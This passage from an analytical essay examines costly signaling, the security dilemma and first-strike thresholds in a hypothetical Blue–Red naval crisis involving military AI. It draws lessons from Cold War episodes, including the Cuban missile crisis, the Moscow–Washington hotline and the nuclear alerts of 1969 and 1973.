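A bluffing Blue could also raise the risk a little, so Red still has to work out whether Blue is bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a determined government can distinguish itself from a bluffer. It can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a mobilization, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down.

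Suppose that making Red retreat is worth 40 units to a Blue government that would fight, and only 10 to one that is bluffing. A naval deployment that costs 15 units would, if it worked, leave the determined government 25 ahead and the bluffer 5 behind, so only the determined government has reason to order it. A president can instead use the method called tying hands, for example by promising on television to defend the strait. The president loses nothing if Red backs down, but would face angry voters after breaking the promise.

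In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands with a public promise than by spending money on a deployment. The money is gone even if the deployment works, while the promise harms the leader only if Red challenges it. But the promise also raises the risk of war, because a leader who has made it can no longer easily back down. Fearon admits it is puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

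Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more types of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Quek estimates that one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. Reducible costs are up-front payments that the sender can partly recover by doing what it said it would do. A state that builds bomb shelters, for example, recovers some of their value only if it fights. Quek ran experiments on how credible people found each type. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If governments react the same way, a token deployment may not make a signal more credible.

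There is some evidence that politicians read costly signals roughly as the theory predicts. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's signals affected how members of Israel's parliament judged another state's resolve.

Reiter objects that governments hardly ever tie their hands over war, even when they appear to, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. They write loopholes into alliance treaties, keep computers away from the decision to start a war, and prefer to signal by sinking costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. Reiter also argues that no state since 1945 has deliberately created a risk of accidental war to frighten an opponent, and that accidental wars almost never happen. The point about motives is persuasive, but the low number of accidents is weaker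 evidence that crises were safe. If the world had been through 20 crises, each with a 10 percent chance of accidental war, there would be about a one in eight chance that none caused one.

### When defence looks like attack

So far Blue has wanted Red to believe that it would fight. On the night of the explosion it also needs Red to believe that it will not attack, and it cannot easily use the same submarines to show both. This is a case of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the dilemma in 1978 in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that two states that want only security can therefore end up as rivals, and even at war. How bad the dilemma gets depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether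 defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A minefield across Blue's own harbour threatens nobody who stays away, but a submarine looks the same from a satellite whether it is there to protect a coast or start a war.

Part of the danger is that leaders can overestimate how strongly a rival's military moves indicate an attack. Suppose Red starts with a 5 percent estimate that Blue is preparing to attack. Blue would send its submarines out 90 percent of the time if it were preparing to attack and 60 percent of the time if it were merely frightened, so their departure should raise Red's estimate only to about 7 percent. But Red's leaders know that they ordered no attack, and it may not occur to them that Blue is frightened. If they think that a peaceful Blue would send its submarines out only 10 percent of the time, their estimate rises to 32 percent.

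### The pre-emption threshold

How much that mistake matters depends on Red's threshold for striking first. In the first invented case, the threshold was 60 percent, because Red would lose 60 units by striking first and 100 if Blue struck first. In general, if Red loses L1 by striking first, L2 by being struck first and nothing if there is peace, the threshold is L1/L2.

If both sides have forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, Red gains very little by striking first. With L1 at 95 and L2 at 100, Red should wait unless it is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. Suppose Blue then demonstrates that it can find and destroy Red's mobile missile launchers. A Blue first strike would leave Red almost defenceless, so L2 rises, say to 158. L1 is still 95, so the threshold falls to 60 percent. Two independent alarms, which brought Red's estimate to 81 percent in the earlier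 example, would now be enough to start a war, although they would not have been before the demonstration.

Showing that Blue's missile submarines can stay hidden at sea has the opposite effect, because Red learns that striking first would not save it from retaliation. L1 rises towards L2, and the threshold rises towards 100 percent. Both displays show strength, and Blue probably felt safer after each.

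Daniel Ellsberg worked this out at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he calls the threshold the "critical risk" and warns that any warning system will periodically produce ambiguous signs of attack, which a state with a low threshold might rationally act on. One example was a proposal to put medium-range missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe, which would have lowered both sides' thresholds. The missiles would have made an American first strike much worse for the Soviets, and they would have been of little use to the Americans unless fired first, because Soviet missiles and bombers could easily destroy them. Judged only by the damage they could do to the Soviet Union, they looked like a modest gain.

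Schelling noticed that this reasoning can reverse the usual case for disarmament. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them leaves its victim with 100, the minimum it needs. If both have 400, the victim keeps 200 and is much safer. But if better tracking gives each attacking missile a 75 percent chance of success, the victim with 400 keeps only 100. A state that fears AI-assisted tracking may therefore build more missiles.

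Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examines whether this could lead two rational players into war. Suppose each side starts with a 10 percent fear that the other will attack, then adds to that half of the fear it attributes to the other. Red goes from 10 to 15 percent, which takes Blue to 17.5, and both eventually settle at 20. If each adds four-fifths instead of half, they settle at 50. Ellsberg suggested that the effect is strongest when both thresholds are low, because less fear would then make the other side shoot.

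### Strength that nobody can see

A government that wants to influence a rival in this way has to show the rival something, and it cannot parade software. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, cites this episode and argues that there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for advanced AI, so neither side is likely to know when the other has made a decisive advance. Public tests measure how well a commercial model reasons or writes code, but not how well a secret system finds submarines when somebody is trying to fool it.

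Observers can misjudge hardware too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, retells the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships looked feeble because their better missiles were hidden inside the hull. The cases in Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, a study of how governments choose which weapons to reveal, include three aircraft, the B-1 and B-2 bombers and the F-117. Observers can at least look at a ship or an aircraft, whereas a photograph of the computers running a program that finds missile launchers would not show what the program can do.

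Blue could prove that its program works by telling Red where Red's launchers are, but Red would then quickly move them. *Conceal or Reveal?* describes this dilemma for secret capabilities in general. A state can't impress an adversary with a capability it keeps secret, but revealing the capability lets the adversary counter it. Most earlier work concluded that states should conceal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes gain by revealing them. States are more willing to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could find a countermeasure.

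AI has a mixed result on Green and Long's test. Copying software is cheap, so losing one copy matters little. But if Red learns that Blue recognises its launchers by, say, the trucks that travel with them, it can send the trucks somewhere else, which makes every copy less useful at once. Holmes thinks a government can often avoid choosing between disclosure and secrecy by revealing what a weapon can do but not how it does it. For a missile, that might mean announcing the range and keeping the guidance system secret. This works less well for a tracking program, because Red has reason to start buying decoys as soon as it learns that the program works, even if it doesn't know how.

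A convincing demonstration that Blue can find Red's launchers also lowers Red's threshold from 95 to 60 percent. Blue could avoid this by keeping the program secret, for as long as the secret held, but then the program would deter nobody. For crisis stability, Blue would do better to demonstrate AI that protects its own forces, for instance by warning its submarines when something is following them.

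The Modern War Institute essay points out that AI will help those who hide as well as those who search. It could add false objects to satellite images, and underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine. The essay leaves open whether the resulting uncertainty would calm a crisis or inflame it, since it may weaken the case for striking first but may also lead to arms racing and more aggressive spying. Under the threshold, the effect depends partly on what Red is uncertain about. If Red can't tell Blue's real launchers from decoys, it must expect heavy retaliation after a first strike, so L1 stays high and Red waits. If Red can't tell whether Blue has found Red's launchers, it may assume that Blue has and raise its estimate of L2. Good hiding therefore steadies a crisis when the potential attacker knows about it, but helps less when each side suspects that its own hiding places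 have failed.

### Machines that read signals and machines that send them

In October 1973 an American president's advisers could put nuclear forces on alert and expect Soviet officials to notice and wonder what they meant. Software may now detect many such signals. DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which reproduces the summary of a RAND study, says that deterrence used to depend mostly on people trying to understand other people. It can now also involve people trying to understand machines, machines classifying what people do, and machines reacting to other machines.

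Restraint may be the first signal that software misses. Suppose Blue sends out four of its twelve submarines and leaves its bombers unarmed. An experienced Red admiral might conclude that Blue is worried but not about to attack. A program that scores departures would record four warning signs and nothing for the eight submarines still in port. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* raises the broader worry that states may become worse at sending and reading signals as software handles more of the fighting and intelligence work.

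This argument is about how such systems might work, and a better-designed program could do the reverse. It could track all twelve submarines at once, and might detect the eight that stayed behind more reliably than a tired analyst would. But someone would have to plan in advance for it to treat the absence of an action as evidence. Otherwise, if a president holds back the bombers as a gesture, the system may have no category for it.

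Delegating action to machines can be a signal. If retaliation is automatic, an attacker can't hope that a shocked president will hesitate. Schelling explored this idea and later advised on *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a Soviet "doomsday machine" works on the same principle. According to the Modern War Institute, some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled "dead hand" that would guarantee retaliation, and North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

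An automatic response to a real nuclear attack would raise L1 for anyone thinking of striking first, which should steady a crisis. One objection is that the machine would also respond automatically to a false alarm. AI adds a less obvious objection. A commitment works only if the adversary believes that nobody can undo it, and people can rewrite or switch off software in minutes. Unless Red can inspect the machine, it has little reason to believe Blue's announcement that a computer is in charge. Reiter argues that no state, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has tried to make its threats more credible by giving a computer the power to start a war.

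States seem more likely to delegate smaller decisions to automated systems. Just Security describes a scenario in which states threaten an automated response to any ship or aircraft that crosses a line. In the strait, such a threat would mean that a Red captain could start a war by crossing the line, even by mistake.

### The claim that AI superiority deters

Many people who favour racing ahead in AI believe that a large enough lead would keep the peace by itself. They reason, plausibly, that if Blue would clearly win a war, Red gains nothing by starting one and should accept a settlement that reflects Blue's strength. The Modern War Institute essay quotes a report that compares a country that alone has superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field) to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

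For this to work, Red has to know that it would lose. In the earlier example, two states can divide $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both know that Blue has an 80 percent chance of winning, they prefer any split that gives Blue between $60 and $100 to fighting. If Blue's advantage is in software that Red can't see, and Red still thinks the odds are even, Red expects $30 from a war and won't let Blue have more than $70. The range of possible deals shrinks from $40 to $10. If Blue's true chance is 95 percent, Blue expects $75 from war, but Red's limit is still $70, so there is no split that both prefer to fighting.

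Blue may also be wrong about its own strength. Horowitz warns that militaries in the early, overconfident stage of a technology may believe AI gives them a surveillance advantage and take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

If Red instead sees the advantage clearly and expects it to grow, peace looks worse to Red than it did before. The threshold of L1/L2 no longer applies, because it holds only if Red loses nothing when there is no war. Ellsberg's original formula allows for such a loss. If L0 is Red's loss from a peace in which Blue can dictate to it, the threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0).

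| What Red expects to lose in peace (L0) | Threshold when Red's forces are vulnerable (L1 = 60, L2 = 100) | Threshold when Red's forces are secure (L1 = 95, L2 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% |
| 30 | 43% | 93% |
| 50 | 20% | 90% |
| 70 | Red strikes even if it is sure that Blue won't | 83% |

The last entry in the middle column is preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be worse off later. *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, but argues that rivals might still act on the belief that it would. The right-hand column shows how much depends on secure forces. If Red is sure it could retaliate, it has little reason to strike, even if it expects to be worse off later.

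Frightened states may also turn to automation. Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in them. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. Fear of losing a fast conventional war could also push a weaker state to plan to launch on warning, or to authorize local commanders in advance to fire. Blue's superiority would then have made its opponent more nervous and error-prone.

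The arguments on both sides are still theoretical, but they suggest that the kind of superiority matters more than the amount. A lead in stopping landings or protecting submarines should deter without doing much harm. A lead in hunting the other side's nuclear forces is the most likely to provoke an attack, and doubts about its size add to the risk. The Modern War Institute essay therefore advises American officials to tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons.

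### Costly signals about AI

If displays of AI strength are this risky, governments might use costly signals to show restraint instead. The main study of this idea is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It applies the four types of cost to AI and looks at three cases: military AI, American promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models.

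| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in CSET's study |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, promises to test models |
| Sunk | At once, whatever happens | Licensing rules, large testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once, but it can earn some back | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

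CSET defines a costly signal as one that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down. That describes tied hands well but does not fit a testing facility, which the sender has to pay for whether or not it keeps any promise. A facility shows that a government cares about testing, but gives very little evidence of whether that government would attack in a crisis. The study is more useful on how signals go wrong. Some hurt the sender in ways it didn't intend. American talk of democratic AI, for example, may offend partners who don't share those values, and it invites charges of hypocrisy. Companies also send signals, and their interests may differ from their government's. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also suggests that the choice is less whether to reveal an AI capability than how, and through which channel.

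*Demonstrating Restraint* revisits the same four types three years later and casts much more doubt on them, at least where one country might gain overwhelming power. Suppose Blue is ahead in AI and wants to persuade Red not to attack while Red still can. Avoiding that war is worth 50 units to a Blue with modest aims and 250 to a Blue that means to dominate Red afterwards. The aggressive Blue would therefore accept any sacrifice the modest one would, and more readily. In the naval deployment, the honest government had more to gain from sending the signal than the bluffer did. Here it has less, so sunk and installment costs can't show Red which kind of Blue it faces.

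Tied hands are not much better, because the penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh everything Blue could gain by dominating Red. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. The president who made the promise may also have left office before it is broken. According to the paper, reducible costs are more promising. For example, Blue could hand over valuable assets that it gets back only if it keeps its word, though these costs too would have to be enormous. Blue could also build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help with domination. Red would then have to verify that the systems it knew about had these limits and that Blue was not hiding others.

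The paper acknowledges that these are worst cases. Red may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that Blue would abuse it, and then even partial reassurance could keep Red from attacking. The problem also plays out over years rather than hours. In the strait, Blue needs a signal that would set back an attacker more than a frightened defender. It could send one by ordering its submarines back to port, where Red's satellites can count them. If Blue were planning to attack, it would be giving up its best chance of surprise. But submarines in port are easy to destroy, so Blue would have to be fairly sure that Red would not attack before it gave the order.

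## Private talks and shows of force in Cold War crises

In October 1962 the American and Soviet governments judged each other's intentions under much the same fear as Blue and Red, and they used both private talks and shows of force. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy spent six days weighing his options with a small group of advisers known as ExComm before he announced the discovery on television on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

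### The Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy's main show of force was a naval "quarantine" of Cuba. From 24 October, American warships would stop any vessel carrying weapons to the island. Kennedy avoided the word "blockade" because a blockade counts as an act of war. Also on 24 October, the command that ran American nuclear bombers and long-range missiles went to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for nuclear war. Its commander confirmed this to his bases by uncoded radio so that Soviet listeners would hear it. Both moves signalled resolve because they raised the risk of a clash, but they also left Khrushchev time to back down.

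Soviet records suggest that American pressure worked quickly and then began to wear off. According to notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings, released decades later, Khrushchev proposed on 25 October to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Two days later he told his colleagues that he doubted the Americans would attack now, and he demanded more in return. Each day without an attack was some evidence that Kennedy would never order one, so Kennedy's caution made the threat from his ships and bombers less credible.

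The Americans had also misjudged the strength of the opponent they were threatening. Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them in that time, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Kennedy's advisers debated air strikes and an invasion without knowing the warheads were there.

**Khrushchev's first offer took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full.** He made it in a private letter on 26 October, which the American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and transmit. It would have missed Blue and Red's six-hour deadline. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had added this demand himself, but some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether hardliners had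 overruled him. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* begins with the advisers confused over which letter was the real offer. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2024) describes them making decisions on speculation because diplomatic channels were too slow and formal for the missile age.

According to what the History News Network calls the traditional view, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, suggested accepting the first letter and ignoring the second. The White House did roughly that in public, but it also answered the second letter in private.

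**The talk with Dobrynin.** On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. Kennedy first said that an American reconnaissance plane had been shot down over Cuba that day and that the military wanted to fire back the next time. He warned that the United States would bomb the missile bases if it had to, that the Soviet Union would then probably respond in Europe, and that millions would die. He then repeated the public offer, under which the Soviet Union would stop work on the bases and make the missiles unusable under international control, and the United States would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade.

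Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing them, but needed four or five months to do it and could say nothing about it in public. NATO had formally approved the bases, and an open trade would look like a betrayal to the allies. Only two or three other people in Washington knew of the offer. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, insisted that this was a request and not an ultimatum, and gave Dobrynin a direct telephone number for the White House.

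The conversation combined a threat with a concession that the president could not have made in public. This fits Kurizaki's argument that privacy lets a leader give way with less political damage, although here both leaders were giving something up. Part of the threat resembled Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Kennedy mentioned in passing that many generals, and not only generals, were "itching for a fight", and that the president might lose control of events. Dobrynin could not know whether Kennedy was admitting a real fear or bargaining. The warning had some basis, since the Office of the Historian's *October 27, 1962*, a list of declassified American records, includes notes of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussing retaliation for the lost plane that same day.

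Khrushchev also had to trust the promise about Turkey, and he tried to get it in writing. On 30 October Robert Kennedy returned Khrushchev's letter. According to Dobrynin's report of that meeting, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy explained that such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. That gave the Soviets more reason to believe him than an assurance alone. They could also check for themselves whether the missiles left Turkey, which they did in April 1963.

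The Americans also had little trust in the Soviets, whose officials had used private contacts to deny that there were offensive missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin noted that Kennedy kept bringing up "deception" at their meetings. The back channel worked despite these recent lies, perhaps because the Americans could now check photographs to see whether the bases were being dismantled.

The meeting of 27 October may have mattered less than an account hosted by the National Security Archive suggests when it describes the meeting as a turning point. Soviet notes suggest that Khrushchev was already inclined to accept the public terms when Dobrynin's report reached him, and that Robert Kennedy's urgency mostly confirmed Khrushchev's view that he had little time. Khrushchev announced his decision on the radio to save hours. The quarantine, the threat of invasion and the secret offer all pushed in the same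 direction within a few days, so historians cannot separate their effects. American officials also denied for years that there had been a trade, so a generation of readers learned that firmness alone had won.

### A signal mistaken for an attack

The most dangerous misunderstanding of the crisis happened at sea, and neither leader knew about it. Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy, unaware of these torpedoes, dropped practice depth charges to signal that the submarines should surface and identify themselves. These small explosives make a loud noise but do little damage. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the procedure beforehand, and Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining it, but the submarine commanders later said it never reached them.

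On 27 October American ships and aircraft found the submarine B-59. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes repeated rounds of signalling charges that day. To the Americans, the signals seemed to work. According to one naval report, sonar picked up the sound of hatches slamming after the explosions, "leaving no doubt that we had a submarine contact".

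What happened aboard is less certain. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, told a journalist in the 1990s that the charges were exploding around the hull. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard. In a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, he said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. According to Arkhipov, planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights blinded the captain, and aircraft fired more than 300 shells past the boat. He said that a captain in that position could have believed he was under attack, dived at once and used his weapons.

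Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in 2012. In his account, Savitsky did order an urgent dive and call for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

These accounts rely on men's memories 35 to 50 years later, and Ketov was not on the boat. Orlov was aboard but did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he was angry that the story had come out and avoided saying anything about nuclear weapons or his own part. The commanders' draft report from December 1962, written when their memories were fresh, leaves out the incident, though they had reasons to keep quiet. It is hard to say how close Savitsky came to firing. The evidence that he mistook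 signals for an attack is much stronger, and Arkhipov's account suggests that it took a couple of minutes of looking to correct the mistake.

On the same day, American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off over Alaska to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia. The Cold War International History Project (2024) concludes that only "luck and restraint" prevented a catastrophe, and warns against the neat lessons people have drawn from the crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev showed restraint, but they could not restrain people they did not know were in danger, and a direct line between the two leaders would not have reached B-59.

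### The hotline

The two governments set up such a line the following year, under an agreement signed in June 1963. Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had proposed the idea to American officials in 1958, and both governments had shown interest before the Cuban crisis. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, each government agreed to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and there was also a radio link.

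The Moscow-Washington hotline was a pair of teletype machines, which print text sent from far away, and not the red telephone of popular belief. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that its designers rejected the telephone because leaders might speak in anger, phrase things badly, or be hastily translated. Written messages gave them time to think and consult their advisers. A 1971 agreement added satellite links, and a 1984 agreement added the ability to send images.

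The hotline's first major test came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed the Arab states, and the United States was close to Israel, so either superpower could have entered the fighting. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. Neither had used the line in the three weeks before the war, although the danger was obvious by late May.

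The most useful exchange concerned a claim that Moscow could check. Egypt accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attacks, and Soviet newspapers repeated the charge. American diplomats had complained to little effect. On 6 June Johnson objected directly to Kosygin, telling him that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its Mediterranean fleet whether American planes had taken part. The fleet replied that none had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Johnson's denial was easy to make, but it directed Kosygin to evidence that Johnson did not control. Kosygin never told Johnson the result of the enquiry, so American officials kept trying to refute a charge that Moscow no longer believed.

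Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet officers could easily have taken this for an intervention, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Blue could send a similar message before moving its submarines, though it would help less if Red could not see where the submarines went next.

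Kosygin also used the hotline to make threats. On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, he warned that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet to sail towards the fighting but made no counter-threat on the hotline. He replied that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and had no intention of occupying Damascus, and he asked Kosygin to contact the Syrians, because Washington no longer had an embassy there. The two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon credit the calm American replies. But Israel had also taken the territory it wanted by then, so the crisis may have been easier to defuse than it seemed.

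The machines carried messages faster than the governments agreed on and answered them. On 6 June Kosygin sent a message about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had apparently agreed on it. Johnson took another five hours to answer. By then, diplomats at the United Nations in New York were already negotiating, and the Soviet delegation was waiting for new instructions. Speed could also do harm. During the exchange of 10 June, the KGB told one of its officers in Washington to find out over lunch how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened. The lunch took place too late to affect the outcome. If the morning's messages had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide whether to intervene without that information.

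Simon and Simon have interpreted Kosygin's first hotline message, sent on 5 June 1967, in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2017 they argued that it was vague and lacked urgency, and that Soviet leaders had probably drafted it before the war to buy time for the Arab armies. In *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (2020), they present it as the start of a more cooperative relationship. Their later theory is that the hotline matters as a shared symbol. By using it privately in a crisis, each leader invites the other to act as if they trusted each other, even though they don't. This would explain why leaders kept using the hotline after ordinary diplomatic links had become faster. If historians with access to the full correspondence can't tell whether the first message was a peace offer or a diversion, Johnson could hardly have been sure when he received it.

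### A secret alert in 1969

Shows of force are no easier to interpret, and an American nuclear alert in October 1969 was unusually unclear. President Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to end the Vietnam War on acceptable terms. He believed Moscow would try harder if it feared he might do something extreme, an idea he called the madman theory.

For about two weeks from 13 October, the American military raised the readiness of its nuclear forces without telling the public. The historian Jeremi Suri and the political scientist Scott Sagan later reconstructed what happened from American documents. Bombers stopped training flights and stood ready on the ground, ships changed their routines, and near the end B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over Alaska. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted Soviet intelligence to notice without becoming too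 alarmed. Most of the commanders who carried out the orders did not know their purpose.

Probably no one in Moscow knew either. The alert came with no demand, and the Soviet Union had another reason to expect trouble that autumn, because its troops had fought Chinese troops on their border in March. Soviet officers who saw the bombers moving could have connected them with China, Vietnam or an exercise. Dobrynin met Nixon on 20 October, during the alert, and they discussed Vietnam, but neither is known to have mentioned the bombers. The Soviet documents found so far do not show that leaders in Moscow understood the intended message. American troops kept fighting in Vietnam for more than three years after the alert.

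The alert was a costly signal in that it cost money and raised the risk of an accident, but the theory of costly signals assumes that the receiver knows what the message is. In 1962, Kennedy said on television exactly what he wanted before the naval blockade began. When an alert comes without an explanation, the adversary's analysts have to work out what it means, and any software they used would have to do the same.

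### The war and the alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and even friendly governments struggled to work out what was happening. The American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wondered aloud whether Israel's claim to be the victim was "part of an elaborate cover story". The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* explains that he did not know that Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had asked the Israelis hours earlier not to strike first.

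Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, exchanged 30 messages that month. Simon and Simon count 22 through ordinary channels, which were faster than the hotline by then, and eight on the hotline. The two men had met twice and trusted each other somewhat, so at first they saw no need for the hotline. Brezhnev turned to it on 23 October, when Israeli forces were surrounding an Egyptian army and still fighting despite a United Nations call for a ceasefire. The two sides sent five hotline messages that day and three more on 26 and 27 October.

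They sent none on 24 and 25 October, when the danger was greatest. On the evening of the 24th, Brezhnev proposed by letter that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together. If Washington refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone. American intelligence had also seen Soviet airborne divisions go on alert. Kissinger, Schlesinger and a few other officials met late that night, without Nixon, and put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on DEFCON 3, a middle level of readiness. They meant to warn Moscow not to send troops to Egypt, and to show that the Watergate scandal had not made the United States too weak to respond. They expected Soviet intelligence to detect the alert quickly and hoped the public would not hear about it, but American news broadcasts were reporting it by the next morning.

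The most detailed account of the Soviet reaction comes from Victor Israelyan, a diplomat who attended leadership meetings during the war and published a memoir in 1997. He wrote that the leaders had no plan to send troops and had added the threat to make Washington restrain Israel. The alert surprised them, and they did not understand what had caused it. Some wanted to answer with a mobilization of their own. Brezhnev thought Nixon was too nervous and suggested not responding, and the others went along.

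If Israelyan was right, the alert was meant to deter an intervention that Moscow had not decided on, and it nearly provoked an unwanted Soviet mobilization. But he wrote more than twenty years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and he may have known little of what its general staff was preparing. The Soviet paratroopers were on alert, so the Americans had some reason for concern. Washington also pressed Israel hard to stop, and the ceasefire was holding by 26 October. Brezhnev therefore got most of what he had asked for, which explains the end of the crisis at least as well as fear of American bombers does.

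These events also count against the more hopeful theory of the hotline. Brezhnev made his threat only a day after the two sides had exchanged five messages on it. Any trust the line had created disappeared when news came that Israel was still advancing. Simon and Simon acknowledge that trust built this way can't last if words and deeds keep diverging. They also acknowledge that they chose two crises that ended well, so their study can't show how often leaders use a hotline and fail. They know of 11 occasions during the Cold War when either side used the line, and in 2017 they noted that scholars had ready access to the correspondence from only one, the 1967 war.

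### What changed minds in the White House over Berlin

A longer crisis, over Berlin, left enough documents for a different kind of test. It began in November 1958, when Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. The dispute lasted until 1963 and included ultimatums, summits, the building of the Berlin Wall and, in October 1961, a night when American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a street. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, by the political scientists Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min, uses more than 18,000 declassified documents to examine which Soviet signals changed American minds.

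The documents record what Soviet officials said in private, what they said in public, and what the White House wrote about Soviet resolve, or readiness to fight. Katagiri and Min digitized them and analysed them with statistical learning, in which a program finds patterns in more text than a few people could read closely. They could then compare changes in the White House's evaluations with Soviet statements and with material actions such as military moves. This approach includes the thousands of routine messages that officials had to search for the ones that mattered, whereas historians usually pick out a dramatic letter or speech and look for its effects.

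Actions had the greatest influence on the White House, as the theory of costly signals predicts. Private statements came second and public statements last, although public threats are supposed to be harder to fake. Katagiri and Min explain that public statements are noisier. Soviet leaders made many of them, for many audiences, and rarely used them to say precisely what Moscow would do.

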